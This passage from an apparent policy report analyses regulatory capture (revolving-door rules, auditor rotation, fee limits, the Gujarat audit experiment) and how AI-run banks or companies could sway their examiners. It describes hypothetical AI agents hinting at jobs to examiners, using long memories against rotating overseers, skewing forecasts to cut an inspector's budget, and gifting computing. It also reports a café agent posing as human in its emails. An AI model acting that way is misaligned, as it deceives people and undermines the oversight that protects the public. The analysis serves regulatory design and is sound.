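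Employers also seem to pay former officials for their contacts, not only their knowledge. Officials just above the pay threshold could still sell behind-the-scenes advice after leaving, but some gave up thousands of dollars a year to stay below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that those who stayed just below the threshold and then left government were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists. However, the same threshold triggers a ban on advising foreign entities, and the study could not separate the two effects.

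An AI-run bank might value contacts more than an ordinary bank does. The AI can write to an agency as often as it likes, but it has no personal connections there. If officials listen more to a person they know than to a machine, the bank has reason to pay one of their former colleagues a good salary. Andon Labs' café agent made a similar judgment when it signed its emails with human names.

AI companies already recruit former officials. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, is tracking companies in the industry that have hired senior members of the Biden administration. People run those companies, so the hires are only indirect evidence of what an AI-run organization would do.

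### Influence without an offer

The prospect of a future job can influence an examiner before anyone offers one. Charles-Cadogan models this prospect as an option on the company's value. If the new job would pay a share α of the company's value, *V*, and the regulator now earns *K*, the gain from moving is α*V* − *K*, or zero if the regulator does better by staying.

Suppose α is 0.1% and *K* is $200,000. A company certain to be worth $500 million offers the regulator a gain of $300,000. A riskier company, equally likely to be worth $900 million or $100 million, has the same average value but offers an average gain of $350,000, because the regulator can choose not to leave if the company does badly. The regulator therefore benefits from tolerating risk, even if nobody at the company asks for anything. The model does not estimate the size of any real effect, and it applies only when pay follows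 the company's value, as it does with shares.

Hinting at a future job can be enough to influence an official. The lobbyist Jack Abramoff, who went to prison for fraud and conspiracy, wrote that the best way to influence congressional staff was to suggest casually that they join the firm after their public service. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* reproduces the passage, in which Abramoff says of staff who had heard the suggestion, "we own them". This is one lobbyist's boast, but an AI recruiter could easily give the same hint by accident. An agent told to fill a bank's compliance posts might write to every examiner who had dealt with the bank politely. The examiners would learn that being polite to the bank can lead to a job.

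The senior-examiner rule still works here because it applies to the lead examiner regardless of what prompted the offer. It does not cover junior members of the examination team, who may join the bank immediately unless another rule stops them.

### Payments outside the rule

Even a lead examiner can receive money from the bank in ways the rule does not mention. The rule covers pay for four roles, and a person counts as a consultant only when working directly on matters for the bank or on its behalf. The bank could invest in a former examiner's new company or give the examiner's spouse a job. Gift rules may cover some benefits while the examiner is in office, but these would come after the examiner leaves.

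The bank could also ask another firm to make the offer. A former examiner is allowed to join a consultancy that earns most of its fees from the bank, as long as the examiner works for other clients. For the examiner of a single bank, the Fed's regulation covers jobs at the bank and the companies that control it, but not at the bank's suppliers or subsidiaries. An AI-run bank with hundreds of suppliers could ask each of them about vacancies. If one had a vacancy and hired the examiner, the salary would appear in the supplier's payroll records, and an investigator checking the bank would not find it.

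Such an arrangement offers some protection because it influences the examiner only if the examiner suspects who is behind it. But a suspicion can affect a decision without being strong enough to prove that the examiner "knowingly" accepted the bank's money. Research on the SEC's reviews of company filings also suggests that indirect ties matter. According to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, cooling-off rules mostly cover direct ties for a year or two and may underestimate how far professional loyalties extend.

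### Bribery and job negotiations

Bribery law is broader than the cooling-off rule because it covers anything of value. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 201, makes it a crime for anyone to corruptly offer an official something of value to influence an official act, and a separate crime for the official to corruptly accept it in return for being influenced. The official's offense depends on the official's own intent, so an examiner who knowingly trades a good rating for a job commits it even if an AI agent proposed the trade.

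Punishing the bank would be harder. A prosecutor normally proves a company's corrupt intent by proving the intent of someone who acted for it. If an AI recruiting agent worked out on its own that job offers improve ratings, and no person at the bank knew, there may be no human intent to prove. A court could treat the agent's reasoning as the bank's, or hold managers responsible if they saw the pattern and let it continue, but neither is certain. An examiner who is lenient only in the hope of a job may also escape the statute, because no one has offered or agreed to anything.

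Open Casebook explains that federal ethics law, including 18 U.S.C. 208, requires officials to recuse themselves while they negotiate for a job. The duty falls on the official, so it applies whatever the bank intends and whether a person or an AI agent conducts the talks for the bank.

But the recusal duty gives the bank a way to get rid of a strict examiner. Once the examiner starts serious talks about a job, someone else has to take over the case, so the bank gains even if it never hires anyone. Any bank could try this form of influence through capacity, but an AI-run bank could approach the whole examination team in an afternoon. An examiner can defeat the tactic by declining at once, and an agency that required staff to report every approach would soon notice a bank that kept making them.

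## Personal familiarity and rotation

Rotation rules deal with familiarity by making overseers hand over their work after a fixed number of years, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Who has to rotate

Since the 1970s, American accountants have rotated the partners who lead audits. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) trace the practice to congressional investigations of the profession in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. At first, a lead partner could stay for seven years and return after two. Congress shortened the term to five years after the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The current rule (SEC, 2021) applies this limit to the lead partner and to a second partner who reviews the lead's main judgments.

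The European Union goes further and makes "public-interest entities", such as listed companies, banks and insurers, change the whole audit firm. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces the rule's limits as the EU adopted them in 2014.

| Who must rotate | Longest term | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| US: lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
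| US: other partners with a substantial part in the audit | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU: the audit firm | 10 years | 4 years |
| EU: key partners | 7 years | 3 years |

A member state may let a firm audit the same company for up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after the first ten, or for up to 24 if the company appoints a second firm at that point to share the work.

Bank examiners have a similar rule. Every five years, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally reassign the examiners who lead their work on large banks.

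These rules bind the overseer and don't require anyone at the client to be human, but the reasons behind them seem to assume a relationship between people that grows over the years. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) gives the familiarity threat as the reason for limiting a firm's term. The SEC's definition of an audit partner includes one who "maintains regular contact with management and the audit committee".

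### The dispute over the FDIC's case managers

The same idea is central to a dispute about the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises banks. Each of the larger banks it examines has a case manager, who coordinates communication with the bank, reviews the examiners' reports and follows up on problems. After several banks failed in 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how regulators had responded to warning signs. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) criticized the FDIC for letting case managers stay with one bank indefinitely, although it rotates the examiners in charge.

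GAO reasoned that a case manager who stays too long may develop "close relationships with institution management". Examiners at two of the banks GAO selected described biased behavior by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate. Some said that managers had changed their findings without asking them. One examiner in charge did not learn that findings were missing until seeing the final report as it went to the bank.

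This evidence is suggestive but does not show that long service was the cause, since a case manager could favor a bank from the first month. The FDIC complained that some findings seemed to rest on interviews alone. GAO had promised the examiners anonymity, partly because they feared retaliation, so it did not give FDIC management the details.

The FDIC also rejected the remedy. It argued that case managers are themselves a defense against captured examiners, and that they work in regional offices and visit banks only for occasional meetings. GAO narrowed its recommendation to the largest banks but did not withdraw it. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that GAO raised the matter again in a June 2026 letter to the FDIC's chair.

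The FDIC's policy requires rotation for staff who lead the examination of a bank, deal routinely with its officers and staff, and have to be on site. The policy therefore assumes that familiarity develops in person. At an AI-run bank, an examiner might do the whole job remotely and so, on a literal reading, never have to rotate. The Fed's cooling-off rule has a similar gap.

GAO also gives limiting the impact of any one employee as a reason for rotation. That reason holds whoever runs the bank. If a case manager has a blind spot about commercial property loans, rotation limits how long the bank benefits from it, even if the case manager isn't friendly with anyone there.

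### Breaking a tie or expecting a successor

Rotation can make an overseer's reports more honest in two ways. It breaks personal ties, since the next overseer starts without them. The current overseer also knows that a successor will soon go through the same files and may find anything left out. This second effect can begin before anyone moves, and it doesn't depend on friendship.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini isolated the second effect in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2008), a study of a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized businesses in Argentina. Each business had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep a business for more than three years, so the chance of a handover rose sharply at the end of the third year.

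A bad rating reflected poorly on the officer who had been looking after the business. To check whether officers were hiding bad news, the researchers compared the officers' ratings with other banks' ratings of the same businesses.

During the first two years of a relationship, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, businesses rated 2 were no more likely to default than businesses rated 1, after the researchers controlled for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The officers had apparently known which businesses were in trouble, and began to report it when a successor was about to arrive.

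Two further results support this reading. The ratings also improved where the officer ended up keeping the business, so the improvement did not depend on ending their relationship. A second set of ratings, which a computer calculated from repayment records and financial statements, showed no such pattern in the third year, so the businesses themselves had not suddenly become easier to judge.

#### When does hiding a problem pay?

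Career incentives explain why the officers acted this way. An officer who downgraded a business in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer businesses. But if a successor exposed the bad news, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. New officers could report problems in their first six months without hurting their careers.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that reporting a problem costs an officer *D*, and that having a successor expose it costs *mD*. If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding the problem has an expected cost of *pmD*. The officer does better to report when

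*pm* > 1, or *p* > 1/*m*

If *m* is between 2 and 4, the officer reports only if *p*, the chance of exposure, exceeds a threshold between 25% and 50%. This chance is the probability that a successor takes over soon multiplied by the probability that the successor finds the problem. In the following example, *m* is 3, so the officer reports if *p* is above 33%. The other figures are invented.

| Situation | Successor takes over soon | Successor finds the problem | *p* | Officer's better choice |
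|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the term | 10% | 60% | 6% | Hide |
| End of the term | 80% | 60% | 48% | Report |
| End of the term, weaker successor | 80% | 30% | 24% | Hide |

The calculation leaves out anything the officer gains by waiting, such as the chance that the business recovers. But it shows why the effect was temporary and that rotation depends on successors who can find problems.

A loan officer is an imperfect comparison for an overseer, because the officer helps to arrange the loans and so has more to hide than an examiner who only reviews them. Hertzberg and colleagues found a stronger effect among officers who had arranged more lending. But an examiner who has passed a bank three years in a row also has a record to defend. The effect was absent among the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, so rotation may do little to discipline an examiner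 close to retirement.

### Evidence from audits

The evidence is less consistent for auditors. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), studied Chinese companies, where they could see the adjustments that auditors required before accounts were published. Adjustments were more frequent in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year. A departing partner may be more careful because someone else will check the work, and the successor may question what the predecessor accepted.

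Gipper and colleagues found much less in the United States. They used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, on more than 3,300 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of them because the partner had reached the five-year limit. They looked for several signs of a poor audit, including accounts the company later had to correct and faults that inspectors found.

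On average, audits did not get worse as a partner's term went on. There was also little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look, except that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a rotation. The tests could have detected quite small changes in one of the main measures, so the lack of other effects was not due to too little data.

The American result has at least two explanations. Familiarity may have little effect on auditors who face lawsuits and regular inspections. Or familiarity may do harm, but only after more than five years, in which case the rule is working. Gipper and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible and cannot rule it out because the limit applied to nearly every partner they observed. The two studies are also hard to compare directly because the Chinese data include corrections that auditors insist on before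 publication, while the American measures mostly capture errors discovered later.

The successor may also be too close to the predecessor. At large clients, the incoming partner often shadows the outgoing one before taking over. Both belong to the same firm, which suffers if either admits that last year's accounts were wrong. In the Argentine bank, by contrast, a new loan officer could expose a predecessor's mistake without harm.

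A new audit firm has no such loyalty, which is an argument for the European rule. Gipper and colleagues' sample included 431 changes of firm, which had larger effects than changes of partner. The new firm was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's financial controls. Inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firm's work, probably because it did not yet know the client. Replacing several senior members of the audit team had similar but smaller effects.

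This evidence doesn't settle whether the EU is right to make companies change audit firms. The American companies changed by choice, or because the auditor left, and a company in trouble is more likely to change auditors. Some of the weaknesses may have been new, and a routine change after ten years might uncover fewer.

### When the counterpart is an AI system

A company's finance director also leaves eventually, so at most companies the people on both sides of the relationship change. In an AI-run organization, the overseer would still change every five years, but the AI system might stay, with a record of every previous exchange.

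Suppose a bank has had three lead examiners in 15 years. Its AI agents could look up which loans each one sampled, which explanations each accepted and how long it took before each stopped asking. The fourth examiner would arrive knowing none of this. Ordinary banks keep files too, but their staff don't reread 15 years of correspondence before answering an email, and an AI system could. Rotation would then give the bank an advantage, because every five years a new examiner would face a bank experienced in dealing with examiners.

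An AI system's memory can be unreliable, however. Andon Labs' shop agent, for instance, lost its own staff handbook. An organization may also replace its AI model more often than its finance director. But the records can pass from one model to the next, so a new model may start with the knowledge in them.

#### More relationships at once

Rotation rules focus on senior people because executives have limited time and spend it on whoever makes the decision. The SEC's rule covers only partners and people in equivalent positions, so a manager who does most of the daily work can stay on the audit longer. The EU requires firms to rotate their most senior staff one at a time, so the whole team doesn't change at once.

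An AI-run client could give the most junior auditor as much attention as the lead partner. It could remember a trainee's exam dates and answer questions patiently at midnight, and it could do this for forty people at once. When the lead partner left, the successor would inherit a team that already liked dealing with the client. A successor from that team might already have a relationship of several years with the client.

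Moving the overseer to a different organization may not end the familiarity either. If five banks all ran on the same AI model, an examiner who moved from one to another could encounter the same manner, style of explanation and perhaps the same weaknesses. The rules measure familiarity client by client. The SEC counts years of service to a particular audit client, so a partner could spend an entire career auditing companies run by one model without exceeding the limit.

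#### How quickly do people become attached?

A five-year limit makes sense only if familiarity takes years to become harmful. Experiments suggest that people can begin to feel close to an AI system much sooner. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported greater emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a short daily minimum, so the dependence may have caused the heavy use.

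Kleinert and colleagues (2026) tested a much shorter contact, a text conversation of about 15 minutes. Their 492 participants felt closer to an AI system than to a human partner after an emotionally engaging conversation, but only when the researchers had told them the AI was human. The finding is relevant to Andon Labs' café agent, which posed as a human in its emails. An AI-run organization that identifies itself honestly may be less able to make people feel close to it.

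Neither experiment studied auditors or examiners at work, and no participant had to judge the organization behind the chatbot. Examiners mostly discuss capital ratios and overdue loans, which leaves less room for intimacy than the personal conversations in these experiments. The results suggest that attachment can start within minutes or weeks, but they don't show whether it would make a professional lenient.

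If it did, shortening the term would take up a lot of overseers' time. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours jump in a new partner's first year, because the partner has to learn the client's business. An overseer who moved every six months would spend most of each term learning. Limiting the contact itself would take less time. For example, the organization's agents could answer examiners through a shared, recorded channel and in a plain format.

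### Does the successor's check still work?

The case against rotation is that overseers lose knowledge while the organizations they oversee keep theirs. An examiner in the fifth year knows that the bank explained the same losses differently two years earlier. A newcomer may not, and an AI system that produces a fluent account of any transaction could exploit that. In the third row of the table above, a weaker successor made hiding the better choice even at the end of the term. If AI-run organizations are harder for newcomers to understand, current overseers will have less reason to fear their successors, and rotation will lose both of its benefits.

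The case for rotation is that a successor's check does not depend on whether humans or AI run the organization. The loan officers in Argentina reported more honestly because another officer was coming, and the borrowers' side of the relationship played no part. An examiner who has ignored a problem at an AI-run bank has the same reason to worry about a successor. An AI system that has learned how to reassure one examiner may also be less able to reassure another who asks different questions.

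The second argument seems stronger the more the overseer can keep a memory of its own. The EU already requires the outgoing auditor to give the incoming one a handover file. This saves time, but it can also pass on the outgoing auditor's blind spots. A successor who examined a sample of the original records before opening the file would be less likely to inherit them.

Regulators have not always kept good records of their own work. When GAO asked the FDIC for data on its supervisory recommendations (the less urgent changes it asks banks to make), FDIC staff had to compile the data by hand from examiners' spreadsheets. The FDIC told GAO in August 2025 that it had built new tools to track these recommendations. With such a record, a new examiner can see that a bank has promised the same fix three times, even if the bank's agents describe the problem as recent.

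Overseers can also get a second opinion without reassigning anyone. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency hold meetings at which managers, examiners and specialists discuss the findings on a large bank before finalizing them. A specialist who has never communicated with the bank has no relationship to protect, and an examiner who wants to drop a finding has to explain why to other people. These meetings are a weaker check if everyone relies on the same examiner's account of the bank.

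Under the SEC's rule, an audit firm with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners may keep the same lead partner indefinitely if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reviews each of the audits concerned at least once every three years. Small firms get this exemption because they have few partners to rotate, but outside review would also suit an AI-run client, because inspectors re-examine the audit regardless of how the client may have influenced it.

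## Fees and budgets

An overseen organization can use money against its overseer in two ways. If it pays the overseer, it can threaten to take its fees elsewhere. An audit client can do this even if a new lead partner has no ties to its managers, because it still pays the audit firm and can hire a different one next year. A public inspectorate has no paying client, but an organization it inspects can get a legislature or ministry to cut the inspectorate's annual budget.

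### What the fee rules measure

IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) treats any fee that an audit client negotiates and pays as a self-interest threat. It allows the arrangement anyway, and notes that people who rely on company accounts generally accept it. The code forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a client can still reward a favorable result by renewing the contract.

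The main limit is on the share of a firm's income that comes from one client. If a listed company or other public-interest entity supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees two years in a row, the IESBA code requires the firm to consider an outside review of the second audit before it issues its opinion. After five years in a row, the firm must resign unless there is a compelling public-interest reason for it to stay, such as a lack of other firms able to do the work, and a regulator or professional body agrees. If it stays, an outside accountant must review each later audit before the firm issues its opinion. For other clients the threshold is 30% for five years, and the firm only has to consider an outside review. The 2025 edition of the code still uses both figures.

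A firm with $10 million in fees crosses the 15% threshold when one listed client pays it more than $1.5 million. Losing that client would probably mean dismissing staff, which gives the client considerable leverage. A firm with $20 billion in fees would cross the threshold only at $3 billion, far more than any company pays for an audit. In practice the test can't apply to the largest firms, although one of their partners or regional offices may depend heavily on a single client. IESBA recognizes such dependence as a threat but sets no percentage for it. It also forbids firms to reward a key audit partner for selling other services to the partner's own audit client.

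The European Union also uses a 15% test, but gives more discretion to the client's audit committee, the part of the board that deals with the auditor. After three years of fees above 15%, the auditor must discuss the problem with the committee, which can keep the auditor for at most two more years if the fees stay that high.

A separate EU rule caps what an auditor may earn from a client for other services, such as advice, at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. UK law contains the same 70% figure. The cap applies only once the auditor has supplied other services for three years in a row, so on a literal reading a firm could stop for a year and restart the count.

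The cap deals with a less visible kind of pressure. A listed company attracts attention if it dismisses its auditor, but it can let a consulting contract with the auditor lapse without explaining why to anyone.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse, bans auditors from selling their listed clients bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and several other services. The EU has a similar list that also covers payroll and much tax work, though member states may allow some of the tax work. Such bans also reduce how often auditors review their own work.

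| Rule | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 15% test | One client's share of the firm's fees | A partner who depends on one client of a very large firm |
| EU 70% cap | Fees for other services compared with audit fees | A large audit fee that the firm is afraid to lose |
| US service ban | The type of service | The audit fee, and any service that is still legal |

All three rules leave the client to choose and pay its auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They cite research by Strobl and Xia suggesting that who pays a credit rating agency affects its ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The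 ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test a change in who chooses and pays the auditor. A court had ordered high-polluting plants there to hire private auditors. An auditor visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its water and air pollution, and reports to the regulator, which can fine the plant or close it.

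The system already had several insulation rules. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could withdraw the license of an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At the average fee, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

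#### What the researchers changed

The study covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. The researchers placed 233 of them at random in a reformed system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
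2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

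Auditors in the reformed system knew about the back-checks. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system to measure how honest its auditors were. They did not warn those auditors or give the results to the regulator.

#### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely complied attracted less attention than one that reported very little pollution. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. It also raised the pollution that auditors reported by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. Under the old system, they had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations.

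In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared reports within each firm, they found that firms reported more truthfully at the plants where someone other than the plant paid them and might check their work, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. That makes sense, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

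The experiment is unusually good evidence because it traces the effects of a reform to auditors' pay all the way to the plants' smoke and wastewater. But it took place at small and medium-sized plants in one state, where the existing audits were very poor. Auditors of American listed companies already face lawsuits and inspections, so the same reform would probably improve their reports less.

#### Which part of the reform worked?

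Two parts of the reform depend directly on who chooses and pays the auditor. The others would work, at least partly, against other channels.

| Part | What it changes | Channel-neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant cannot choose or dismiss its auditor | No |
| Flat pay from a central pool | The plant cannot withhold payment | No |
| Pay that covers the work | The auditor can afford to take measurements | No, it restores capacity |
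| Back-checks | Someone else measures the same pollution | Yes |
| Bonus for accuracy | An honest reading earns more | Yes, if the back-checks are sound |

Assignment and central pay prevent a plant from using the fee as an inducement, so *k* falls to zero for that channel in the earlier inequality for honest reporting, *r* + *pF* ≥ *kS*. A plant can still offer a bribe, but back-checks raise *p*, the chance of discovery, and the bonus raises *r*, the reward for honesty.

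The experiment cannot separate these effects because every plant in the reformed system received all the changes. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the bonus improved accuracy on its own, but they did not randomize it separately.

They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and accept a bribe as well. Without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract clients, so back-checks alone would be a weak incentive. If the price did not cover the cost of measuring, an honest auditor would lose money. The claim that back-checks alone would be weak seems to depend on the penalty, though. If an auditor lost its license after one failed check, a reputation for leniency would be worth very little.

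Even a modest rate of checking is likely to catch an auditor who lies often. Suppose each false report has a 20% chance of a back-check, and a back-check always exposes it. An auditor who files one false report has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, for an auditor who files ten.

Back-checkers also need protection from influence. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges belonged to a different class of auditor and could never compete to audit the plants they checked, so they had no clients there to please. Surprise also mattered, because auditors scheduled their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters just for the visit. An unannounced back-check would catch this, but it might also make an honest auditor look inaccurate for correctly measuring an unusually clean day.

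### How an organization can influence a budget

Public overseers usually get their money from a legislature or a ministry. An organization that wants less oversight can tell lawmakers that the inspectors are wasteful, or ask a friendly minister to postpone new posts. If the budget falls, the overseer makes fewer visits. Suppose an inspectorate makes 50 visits a year to 200 factories, so each factory can expect one every four years. A 40% cut leaves 30 visits, or one every six years and eight months, so the factories have less reason to fear an inspection.

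One obstacle to this kind of influence is that the benefit spreads across the whole industry. Suppose a budget cut would save each of 100 banks $50,000 a year, and a campaign for the cut costs $200,000. Any bank that paid for the campaign alone would lose $150,000 in the first year, while each competitor saved $50,000. A trade association can solve the problem by collecting $2,000 from each bank.

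A public agency with its own inspector general does not face this obstacle. The inspector general checks only that agency, so the agency gets the whole benefit of a cut to the inspector general's budget. In the US, the head of the agency also forwards the inspector general's budget request to the president. The president's budget must show the inspector general's own request, so Congress can see any cut, but Congress does not have to restore the money.

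#### Independent funding

Independent funding removes the annual negotiation. For example, a regulator can set the rate of a levy that every company in the industry must pay. A bank that dislikes its examiner's report still owes the same amount, much as a Gujarat plant could not withhold an auditor's fee from the central pool. A levy works less well when companies can choose their regulator, because they can take their payments with them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator that relied on fees from the institutions it supervised.

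The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoids both problems by drawing its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress. But in July 2025 Congress lowered the bureau's maximum draw from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses. Earlier that year, the bureau's acting director had declined to draw any money for the next quarter. Independent funding makes it harder to punish an overseer for one unwelcome report, but it offers little protection against a new law or a director who declines the funding.

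### What changes when AI runs the organization

#### Fees

The 15% test, the 70% cap and the service bans apply whether a person or an AI system runs the client. An AI system that controls a company's bank account can dismiss an auditor as easily as a finance director can, so it has the same leverage over the auditor's fees.

An AI running a company might use the power to replace its auditor more often than human managers do. Changing auditors takes up managers' time, which is one reason companies don't do it every year. An AI-run company could ask 20 audit firms for bids every spring and read each firm's published opinions to see how often it had criticized a client. If the company kept choosing firms that rarely did, auditors would soon learn that criticizing clients loses them work.

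An audit fee could fall below the cost of an honest audit without anyone intending it. In Gujarat, strong price competition had this effect. A purchasing agent told to cut costs could do the same by accepting the lowest bid from a licensed firm. Bans on outcome-based fees would not prevent this, because the fee would not depend on the outcome. IESBA lists client pressure to reduce the fee as a factor auditors should consider when judging threats to their independence, but auditors have to make that judgment while bidding for the work.

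Several AI-run companies could also influence one auditor together without crossing the threshold. If five companies each supplied 4% of a firm's fees, the firm would depend on them for 20% of its income. If all five ran on the same AI model, and that model tended to replace auditors who challenged its valuations, the firm could lose them all for the same reason. The code would still treat them as separate clients unless they had common ownership or control. There is no evidence yet on whether companies that share a model would behave so similarly, though an audit firm could easily ask its clients which model they use.

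#### Budgets

An AI system cannot vote or have dinner with a committee chair, but an AI-run company could pay people who do. It could hire a lobbying firm, join a trade association or donate to a group that campaigns against regulation. Andon Labs' agents already recruit staff by phone, and hiring a lobbyist is not much harder. US law requires lobbyists to register and name their clients, so part of the spending would leave a record, though donations to campaign groups are often harder to trace.

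The company might have less political influence than its competitors in one respect, because it has fewer employees. Legislators listen to a large employer partly because its workers vote. A company with 5,000 employees at a plant can warn that strict inspections will eliminate jobs in the district, but that warning would not be very convincing from the owner of an AI-run plant with 40 employees.

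An AI-run public agency could reduce its inspector's budget without lobbying for a cut, because its systems might prepare the figures that ministers use to set that budget, such as the number of complaints expected next year. If the systems forecast 300 complaints when 500 would be realistic, a smaller inspection office would look reasonable, and the ministry may believe that it has funded the inspector fully. The US rule on showing both requests helps only if the inspector general knows that the forecast is wrong. An inspector who produced an independent forecast from the original records would be much harder to mislead.

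The agency could also reduce its inspector's capacity to work without changing the budget. US agencies have to provide their inspectors general with office space, equipment and communications. If an AI system managed those services, it might give the inspector's requests low priority because they did nothing for the agency's targets. Laptops might then arrive three months late, and the inspector's budget request, as disclosed to Congress, would be accurate but would not show the delay.

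### Payments in kind

Fee limits work best when the client pays in money. An AI-run organization may offer an overseer something else, such as free computing, which auditors and inspectors increasingly need to analyze large sets of records.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a dollar spent on influence is never worth more than a dollar to the overseer, so *k* cannot exceed 1. This may not hold for spare computing. Suppose a company lets its overseer use idle machines for work that would cost $30,000 elsewhere. If the company's only extra expense is $3,000 for electricity, *k* is 10. In the earlier example the overseer gained $25,000 from honest reporting, so this gift alone could outweigh that gain. But an overseer who can use only $5,000 worth of computing gains at most $5,000, however much the company offers.

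Whether the rules count a company's gift of computing to its auditor depends partly on what the gift is for. In IESBA's 2021 text, audit fees include "other types of remuneration", so computing that a client provides in return for an audit should count. The text sets the 15% test as a share of total fees but does not explain how to convert computing into money. The EU's 70% cap has a similar weakness, because if a client paid for tax advice with computing time, someone would have to price that time before the cap could be applied.

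Computing that a client gives as a favor falls under the gift rule, which is stricter. IESBA forbids an audit firm or a member of the audit team to accept a gift from an audit client unless its value is "trivial and inconsequential". A company might call $3,000 of electricity trivial for a large audit firm, but it could hardly call a thousand such gifts trivial. The rule sets no amount and does not specify whether to value a gift at the giver's cost or the market price. The market price seems better, because the gift influences the auditor through the money it saves them.

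The code also forbids even trivial gifts intended to influence behavior improperly. This rule is harder to apply to an AI agent that gives free computing to everyone it deals with, including auditors. The general ban on non-trivial gifts is easier to apply because it does not require proof of intent.

Free access to an AI model raises the same valuation problem and also gives the supplier some control over the overseer's tools. An overseer could record everything it receives from an organization it oversees at the market price and count the total toward the fee limits. The newest chips may have no settled price, but a rough estimate is better than recording their value as zero.

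#### When the auditor is the one giving

Auditors can also give valuable things to their clients. An auditor's AI tool that reads every invoice may notice that a company pays one supplier twice as much as another for the same part. If the auditor tells the company without charge, the favor may help the auditor keep the client, but it falls outside the 15% test and the 70% cap because both measure only fees.

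The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI-derived insights and auditor independence on November 16, 2026. The guidance applies existing ethical rules and adds no new requirements (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). It covers insights that the auditor passes to a client's managers or board, and technology that the auditor lets them use to produce their own. The FRC sees more risk when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

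The FRC identifies four threats that can arise when auditors offer insights to the companies they audit. The self-interest threat grows when an insight comes from new or proprietary technology that the client may lack, because the auditor may seem to be demonstrating the technology as a "basis for winning future work". A familiarity threat arises when the auditor regularly offers insights on subjects unrelated to the audit, because an informed outsider may conclude that the auditor and the managers are too close. The other two are a self-review threat and a management threat, which arises when the auditor's insights effectively give it a part in running the company. Auditors may still report what auditing standards require, such as weak financial controls, and they don't have to document a formal assessment of every insight.

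The guidance covers gifts from the auditor, so it does not set rules for what an auditor may accept from a client. Under the guidance, though, an auditor can put its independence at risk without receiving any money, and the percentage limits do not cover that risk.

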